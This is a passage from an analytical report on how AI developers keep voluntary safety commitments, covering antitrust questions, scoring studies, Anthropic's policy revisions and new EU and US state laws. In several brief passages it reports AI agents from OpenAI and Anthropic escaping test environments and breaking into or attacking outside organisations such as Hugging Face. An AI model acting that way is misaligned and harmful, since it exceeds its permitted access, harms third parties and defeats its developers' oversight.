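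A company may also decide on its own to delay or cancel a product, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay in November and OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Companies may jointly ask the government for stricter rules, but they face legal risk when they make agreements among themselves.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, less than a week after Altman publicly backed Amodei's call for embedded evaluators, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. They want an injunction and triple damages. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the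 White House to regulate AI.

The plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, describes how the plaintiffs use the companies' caution as evidence against them. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane confirmed the next day that work with rivals was already under way. The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's statement shows the companies knew the risk, and that Altman's and Lehane's statements show they went ahead anyway.

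The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They have to prove an agreement, and several executives praising the same idea is weak evidence of one. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, which does not delay any company's product. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs, but how useful depends on what the companies were working on, because talks about test methods would be much easier to defend than talks about release dates.

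### Obstacle or excuse

In June, before any of these proposals, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. The lawsuit shows that the worry was reasonable. Two weeks before the suit, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged developers in a letter to work together on pacing, saying that coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe (New York State Assembly, 2026). Their support gives the companies no immunity from a federal claim, and triple damages across millions of subscribers would be enormous. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer frameworks and legal protections even for sharing information.

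Sceptics think the companies are exaggerating the problem to win a privilege. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. According to the article, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, much broader than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve that lead, even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

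Lawyers also see more room for cooperation under existing law than the companies' requests imply. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes give joint safety work some protection. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow AI. Most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from regulators. One recalled a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that suppressed competition. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas an agency can withdraw guidance that no longer works. The Chamber is a business lobby that chose the experts itself, and it did not publish a count of their answers.

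Several of the experts favoured a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Requesting one would force developers to write down what they wanted to agree on, and the department could reject anything broader than safety required. But the letter does not stop private lawsuits. If the four companies had obtained one in August, the subscribers could still have sued in September. The best argument for an exemption is that it could have protected the companies from that claim.

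The legal fear is a good explanation for why developers have not agreed to a delay, but it does not explain well why the Forum has not said what its members have fixed, or why there has been no second round of mutual tests. Developers could show that they are serious about joint limits by drafting one and submitting it to the department for review. A refusal would be solid evidence that the law was the obstacle. A statute that imposed the same limit on every developer would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Developers also could not drop the limit when it became expensive.

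## Studies that score companies against their promises

Scoring studies ask the same questions about every company that made a promise, including companies that no tester or investigator has visited.

### Turning a vague promise into questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind. It scored all 16 companies that signed the eight White House commitments of 2023. The White House had not specified what would count as keeping a commitment, so the researchers split the commitments into 30 short passages and wrote a yes-or-no test, called an indicator, for each.

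In the seventh commitment, for example, companies promise to prioritise research on harms to society and "commit generally" to four activities. The text does not define these activities, so the researchers had to add a lot to turn them into four questions.

| Question | What counted as a yes | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company empower its trust and safety team (the staff who deal with abuse of its products)? | It names such a team and shows that the team has the resources and authority to act | 2 |
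| Does it advance AI safety research? | It produces research or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 |
| Does it advance privacy? | It reduces privacy risks from what its models write or from the user data it stores | 10 |
| Does it protect children? | It works with child-protection organisations and designs services or tools to prevent abuse | 11 |

The result of the first test depended on how the study defined "empower". Google and Inflection passed because their documents described safety checks before launch and a team with authority to block malicious users. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many safety researchers but failed because the study found no document showing that a trust and safety team had such powers. On the fourth question, Meta passed for its work with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.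 The study gave credit for a constructive step even if the company's other actions contradicted it, so a yes means less than most people would mean by keeping a promise to protect children.

The researchers used only documents that the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two of them separately judged all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Since about half the answers were yes, random guessing would have produced agreement about half the time. The scorers' agreement rate was roughly halfway between that and perfect agreement. The wording of the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements.

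The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest with 13%, or four points. Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, while the others had more than 15. All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but none met the criterion for helping citizens understand AI.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them scored zero, and only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting employees who might steal or leak a model. (One of the study's tables gives 23%, because it credits Palantir with full marks that the text does not.)

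All of these scores describe companies at the end of 2024. They cannot be used to rank today's developers, several of which have since rewritten their safety policies and released far more capable models.

### Who published a safety framework

The companies' promise in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 needs much less interpretation. Sixteen companies signed originally and four joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty as having published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

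Six others had published nothing of the kind, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI of China, Inflection of the United States, Mistral of France and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts these two as failures, for a total of eight. More recent evidence covers only some of these companies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework in June 2026, which made them more than a year late.

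The leading American developers all published the document they had promised by a set date, but at least six of the twenty signatories did not. Publishing it took little effort and anyone could check whether a company had done so, which suggests that companies do not reliably keep a promise just because outsiders can check it.

Some of the published frameworks omit parts of what the companies promised in Seoul. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. By December 2025, only six companies, fewer than a third of the signatories, had included both of the halting conditions they promised: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. METR recorded whether a framework included each condition but did not grade how firm it was.

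### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the contents of the same twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The researchers work for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They published a score for each of the 780 judgements, along with their reasoning, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement, so a company can challenge any score it thinks is unfair.

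Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A hypothetical company that matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion would have scored 54%, which the researchers call the "peer ceiling".

| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
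| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

The scores in the last row are the hardest to excuse. Even the ceiling for risk analysis is only 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers of AI. But companies in other industries have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described an executive risk officer in any detail. A developer could fix both without new science, though it would have to employ someone whose job is to object to its decisions.

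All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would accept. Their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that promises only that it may consider a pause can continue development without breaking its promise, and outsiders have nothing to check. Stelling and colleagues conclude that frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping outsiders hold them to account.

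The low scores also reflect a demanding standard. The criteria are based on a proposal whose lead author was Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, so SaferAI was partly marking companies against its own idea of a good framework. The researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also warn that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that a company may do more or less than its framework describes.

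### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tries to assess companies' conduct as well as their documents. The Summer 2026 edition of its index scores nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Staff gathered company documents, press reports, incident reports and safety benchmark results up to 3 June 2026. They also sent out a survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

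Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the scores for the six areas.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ = 4.3) | Grade for safety framework | Has it published a framework? |
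|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D− | No, though it signed in Seoul |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | No; did not sign |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No; did not sign |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No, though it signed in Seoul |

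Small differences in these grades mean little. The index gives OpenAI a C, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported, but one passage of the index lists the grade as a C+. OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. It had earned a C+ in the previous edition, but the institute has since added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and those changes alone could account for the drop. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too wide for such changes to explain.

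The reviewers harshly criticised how weakly the frameworks bind the companies that wrote them. The institute concluded that "these frameworks have weak teeth". OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and Meta's framework gives the company's board no power over releases. xAI had set some numerical thresholds, but had no procedure for how crossing one would affect the decision to release a model. The reviewers also criticised the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier promises to pause.

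Two studies of frameworks both ranked Anthropic first, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they were not fully independent. The institute took its indicators for this area from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, though its own reviewers did the grading. SaferAI gave Anthropic 34%, while the institute's reviewers gave a later version of its policies a B−. The ranking is therefore more informative than the marks.

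### What a good score leaves out

A company can publish excellent documents and still have a serious accident. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a period that began just over three weeks later. Anthropic got the best grade for current harms, although one of its models had broken into outside systems in January. The reviewers could not have marked it down for this because Anthropic did not discover the incident until August.

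These two cases show that a grade for harms depends partly on which harms are known, which favours a company that doesn't look very hard. They don't show that the ranking was wrong, since a company near the bottom may have had worse accidents and never searched its records.

In the White House study, by contrast, silence lowered a company's score because missing evidence counted as failure. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reports required companies to publish anything. A company that protected its model weights well but kept quiet to avoid helping thieves could score zero, while a rival with weaker protection could score points by describing it. The 17% average therefore shows how little companies had disclosed about their security, and may be almost no guide to how secure they were. The Future of Life Institute left spending on weight protection out of its index because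 companies so rarely disclose it. Wang and colleagues reasonably reply that each of their three tests on weights had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping an attacker.

Some companies also received points for indicators that did not apply to them. Four of the 30 indicators concern ways of marking or identifying AI-generated sound and images, and a company whose models produced neither got all four points automatically. These made up at least a third of the points received by Scale AI, which is best known for supplying training data. They made less difference to Anthropic, whose score would fall only from 80% to 77% without those four indicators.

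Publishing more can only help a company scored on yes-or-no indicators, but a panel of reviewers can also hold a disclosure against it. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing related to its internal use of models, and it admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers rightly urged it to assess the risks before such use, but companies that had disclosed nothing on the subject avoided that criticism.

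The scorers also have opinions about AI policy. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that a lack of regulation had let competition take priority over safety. One of the seven reviewers runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Companies can gain credit in the index for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could keep every promise to a government and still lose marks on both. Readers can regrade the companies using the evidence the institute publishes, but they cannot see whether the panel was divided, because each reviewer's grades are confidential.

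I trust these studies most on simple facts, such as whether Mistral has published a framework, and least on whether a company deserves a D or an F. Neither kind of finding shows what the company would have done without the promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report regularly on how they carried out each commitment, partly to show what they changed because of it.

### Why Frontier Model Forum members scored highest

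The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores in the White House study, averaging 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. A defender of industry partnerships could cite this as evidence that membership makes companies keep their promises.

Part of the gap exists because members earned points for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Without the two indicators on sharing with other companies, members average about 73% and the rest about 42%, and the gap shrinks from 34 percentage points to just over 30.

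A more serious problem is selection, because the companies that joined may already have differed from the rest. Suppose that companies with large safety staffs score 75% whether or not they belong to the Forum, and companies with small ones score 40%. If only the first group joins, members will outscore outsiders by 35 points, which is close to the real gap, even though membership has changed nothing. Large companies can more easily afford both the Forum's meetings and the staff to write safety reports, and the Forum requires applicants to show a record of safety.

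Size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Apple and Nvidia were among the world's most valuable companies at the end of 2024 and scored 13% and 50%, while Anthropic, a far smaller company, scored 80%. The Forum's members all had advanced AI models at the center of their plans and governments already watching them. They would have had reason to publish safety documents even without the Forum.

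Comparing companies that signed at the same time does not show whether Forum membership improves scores either. All six members were among the seven companies that signed in July 2023. The seventh, Inflection, did not join the Forum and scored only 37%, but it was also much the smallest, and one company is too few to separate the effect of membership from that of size.

Membership may still have helped companies keep their safety commitments. The Forum publishes guidance on carrying them out, which leaves members less to work out for themselves. The study cannot measure this effect because it scored each company only once, after all six had joined.

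A better design would score companies at several dates before and after they join the Forum. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, so researchers could use archived web pages to score both, along with similar companies that stayed out. If the two joiners improved by 15 points over a year and the others by 10, the estimated effect of membership would be five points. The scores from before May 2024 matter because a company may expand its safety work first and join the Forum as part of the same plan. Its scores would then have been rising faster than the others' before it joined, and the Forum would not have caused the five-point difference.

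A lottery would deal with selection bias more thoroughly. If twelve developers wanted to join the Forum's planned trial of sharing information with non-members, the Forum could choose six at random to start immediately and have the rest start a year later. All twelve would have volunteered, so any difference between the groups during that year could not be due to one group being keener to take part.

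Researchers should also use a better measure than documents. They could report comparable flaws to all twelve developers and time the repairs, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings. Twelve is a small sample. If the developers' scores varied as much as those of the ten non-members did in 2024, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between the groups could easily be chance. Comparing each developer with its own earlier record would let researchers detect smaller effects. The result would apply to developers outside the Forum that receive its warnings, and might not hold for the six companies that already run it.

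## What happened to promises under competition and under law

Scores from a single date also don't show how promises change. Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the fifth version, it withdrew the best-known promise in the field, which was to stop training more powerful models until its safeguards were ready.

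### Anthropic's promise to pause

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to give people with basic scientific training significant help in making a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model would need after crossing each one. The table compares the last version built on this plan, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the structure introduced in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

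| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | Not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels" | To carry out Anthropic's own plans; of its stronger recommendations for the industry, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Pausing | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (protection against theft by criminals and most other attackers) | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations that depend on competitors |
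| If a competitor is less careful | Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" |
| Reporting | Summaries of tests and safeguards when it releases a model | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic now promises a delay if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. Both promises cover only "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

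If Anthropic built such a model before its safeguards were adequate, while a careless rival was a month behind, neither promise would apply and Anthropic would be allowed to continue. It would have to explain its reasoning in a risk report. If the rival's carelessness was a major part of that reasoning, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, would both have to approve the report.

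Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but those results did not settle the question, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. More powerful models were available by the time such trials ended. Some of the safeguards it would need later were more than any single company could achieve alone. The research institute RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. The company argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost relayed.

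Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It rewrote the promise before ever having to stop under it, so nobody will find out whether it would have complied.

The change divided outside observers. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing risk reports in return. A report admitting that the risk is too high would alarm people less than a pause. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement to a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz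 was more critical, writing that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), METR's policy director, Chris Painter, who had reviewed a draft, thought Anthropic was going into "triage mode" because safety methods were not keeping up with the models.

Much of the anger was about what Anthropic had led people to believe. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the redesign, accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself, but points out that the company could always revise the policy. In comments on the essay, one reader recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had said the policy was binding. Another said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but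 that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy partly support both sides. As Williams and Freund recount, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards whenever a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so readers who still thought the promise unconditional were mistaken. But in version 2.2, Anthropic stated the promise without qualification in the summary and put the exception in a footnote thirteen pages into the policy.

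Anthropic had also made smaller changes when a requirement was about to apply. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard so that the standard no longer covered employees with lasting access to its models' weights, and later that month it activated the standard for the first time. Anthropic said that few employees could steal a model and that the dangers in question mostly did not depend on theft. That may be right, but revising a standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion, and an essay published that month was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*.

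Some later revisions made the policy stricter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction. However, it also stopped giving the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead.

### If a rival releases without safeguards

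By the spring of 2025, all three leading developers had reserved some freedom to respond to a less careful rival. OpenAI did so in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to reduce its safeguards against a type of danger if another developer releases a model that poses the same danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to show that they are.

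These conditions are more demanding than Anthropic's old footnote, but they still give OpenAI a lot of discretion. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 80 and a rival at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large cut, but OpenAI assesses that risk itself. The weaker the rival's safeguards are, the easier it is to argue that weakening OpenAI's would add little danger.

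Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. It recommends some measures for the whole industry and says the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The company did not promise to announce a decision not to adopt them, or to remain more careful than the least careful developer.

OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a more basic complaint, that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. There is no public sign that OpenAI or Google DeepMind has used its clause. The clauses may still matter in negotiations, since a developer that can lower its safety standards to match a rival's has less to lose from the rival's carelessness and less reason to press for a common rule.

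### Late reports and a pause that cost money

Developers have sometimes published promised safety reports late. Google took about three weeks to publish its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its report in August. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a report, saying the model was not at the frontier. That was a reasonable defence given the limited scope of the White House commitments, but customers were using a new model without the information they had come to expect.

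OpenAI's pause of some internal work on Astra in August 2026 is the clearest example of a developer keeping an expensive promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The safeguards could also slow or stop customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

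OpenAI had made this promise more than a year earlier and kept it when it became inconvenient. But it had not specified the safeguards in detail, so it could decide during the pause which safeguards would be enough to end the pause. The Hugging Face attack only weeks before had also given the company strong reasons, apart from the promise, to tighten security.

### Four laws

The European Union and three American states have turned some of these promises into legal duties.

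| Law | When it applies | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers |
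| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar to the other state laws, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

The main duties in California and New York fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the New York thresholds and deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls Illinois's audit rule the first of its kind in any state.

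The penalties differ widely. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The European Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, which could mean $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. A $1 million fine would barely affect the decision of the developer in the earlier example, which would lose $200 million by waiting, but a $600 million fine might well change it.

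### Holding a company to its own words

SB 53 lets the developer decide most of the framework's content, but makes it illegal to break the framework or mislead people about it. The developer may revise the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This is an unusual combination on the scale of constraint, because the developer cannot leave the arrangement (level five) but can rewrite most of its obligations.

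An early dispute over California's AI safety law depended on the wording of OpenAI's own safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had not applied the protections against misaligned behaviour that the framework required for such a model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not, but admitted that the framework was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

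Ambiguous wording in a voluntary promise disappoints people, but under California's SB 53 it can be a legal defence. A developer legally bound by what it writes benefits from making fewer firm commitments. It can also put its legal duties in a separate document, as Anthropic does with its Frontier Compliance Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under the California law. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices beyond what the law requires.

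Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legally required framework lets a company experiment with the policy without risking a fine for every change, but it also makes the more ambitious promises harder to enforce. If Anthropic's old promise to pause had appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, California might have struggled to enforce it as part of the required framework, though the ban on misleading statements could still have applied. Anthropic withdrew the promise less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had published its separate compliance document before the law took effect, which weakens the theory that it was escaping liability.

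The Hugging Face attack also fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, and a group of state attorneys general then wrote to the company. Their letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), faults OpenAI for not confirming that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated.

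On 21 August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, asked California to go further and require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, argues in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, though he adds that the rules may be necessary anyway. The $500 million threshold spares most small developers for now, so his concern would apply mainly if the law later covered more of them.

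### How the EU's Code of Practice uses company policies

The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce "systemic risks", meaning dangers on a very large scale, but it does not specify how much testing is enough. The voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Signatories that follow the Code can use it to show compliance with the Act, while other developers must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

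That chapter draws heavily on what developers were already doing. A signatory writes a safety framework, defines levels of risk, chooses safeguards for each level and reports on each model. Anthropic counts this as one of its policy's successes, along with the California and New York laws. Williams and Freund agree that company frameworks were a foundation for regulation.

The Code also contains a promise close to the one Anthropic withdrew. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they have determined its systemic risks are acceptable. The company still makes the first judgement, as it did under the old Responsible Scaling Policy, but the Commission can now question that judgement and fine the company.

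European law also seems to have made OpenAI address a risk it had stopped tracking. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, saying that it did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. The Code covers harmful manipulation, and so does the compliance document that OpenAI published the following year. The practical effect may be small. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory", has set no detailed risk levels for manipulation, and thinks that monitoring after release usually works better than testing beforehand. But it now has to explain to a regulator how it handles the risk.

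### What the dates suggest

| Deadline | Safety frameworks published around that time |
|---|---|
| February 2025: the Seoul promise falls due | First frameworks from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft; a draft from xAI; a revision from Google DeepMind |
| August 2025: duties under the EU AI Act begin | xAI's final framework (August); another Google DeepMind revision (September) |
| January 2026: SB 53 takes effect | Anthropic's compliance framework (December 2025); Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (February 2026) |
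| August 2026: the Commission gains its enforcement powers | OpenAI's compliance framework (May); Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July) |

Five companies published their first framework in the month the Seoul promise fell due, so the deadline probably affected when they published. The timing is weaker evidence that they would otherwise have published nothing. The EU AI Act had become law in August 2024 and experts were already drafting the Code of Practice, so a company that expected to need a framework for Europe could have finished it early and presented it at the summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published theirs before the Seoul commitments or in the same month.

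Anthropic and OpenAI both state which laws their compliance documents are for. It is harder to tell why a company changed its voluntary policy, especially from the dates alone. By February 2026 Anthropic faced a new state law, stronger competitors, inconclusive tests and a federal government with little interest in safety rules, and any of these could have contributed to version 3.0 of its policy.

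The timing of some revisions matches product launches better than any legal deadline. OpenAI published its clause about rivals on 15 April 2025, the day after it released GPT-4.1 and the day before it released o3. Anthropic narrowed its security standard days before launching Claude Opus 4. A company may loosen a rule because the rule would delay a product, or because it discovers while testing a new model that the rule doesn't make sense. Outsiders can rarely tell which from the published documents. A regulator with the power to demand drafts and internal messages would have a better chance of finding out.

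### The Commission's inquiries

The European Commission now has two cases in which it could use its new powers. By mid-October 2026 its AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other organisations, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The companies have since replied to its questions, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the answers on 6 December. Formal proceedings could begin in December, but *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the decision may slip into January. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

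It may have difficulty doing so. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. But the Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development. If the exemption applies, European law will barely regulate models used only internally until they reach customers. If the Commission does have power over such tests, it could request records that OpenAI withheld from METR's investigators, such as those on earlier incidents.

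### Preparing for law or postponing it

Supporters of voluntary partnerships see them as preparation for law. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argued early on that good voluntary policies could dramatically reduce risk but were no substitute for regulation. The Code of Practice is strong evidence for this view, since its drafters would have had much less to work with if no company had written a framework.

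Critics reply that a company can offer its voluntary work as a reason not to pass a law. OpenAI came close to doing this in August 2025, when it wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom. It suggested that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. The agreements with CAISI contain no known penalties, so the proposal would have let a company replace a binding state law with a partnership it could leave. California still passed SB 53.

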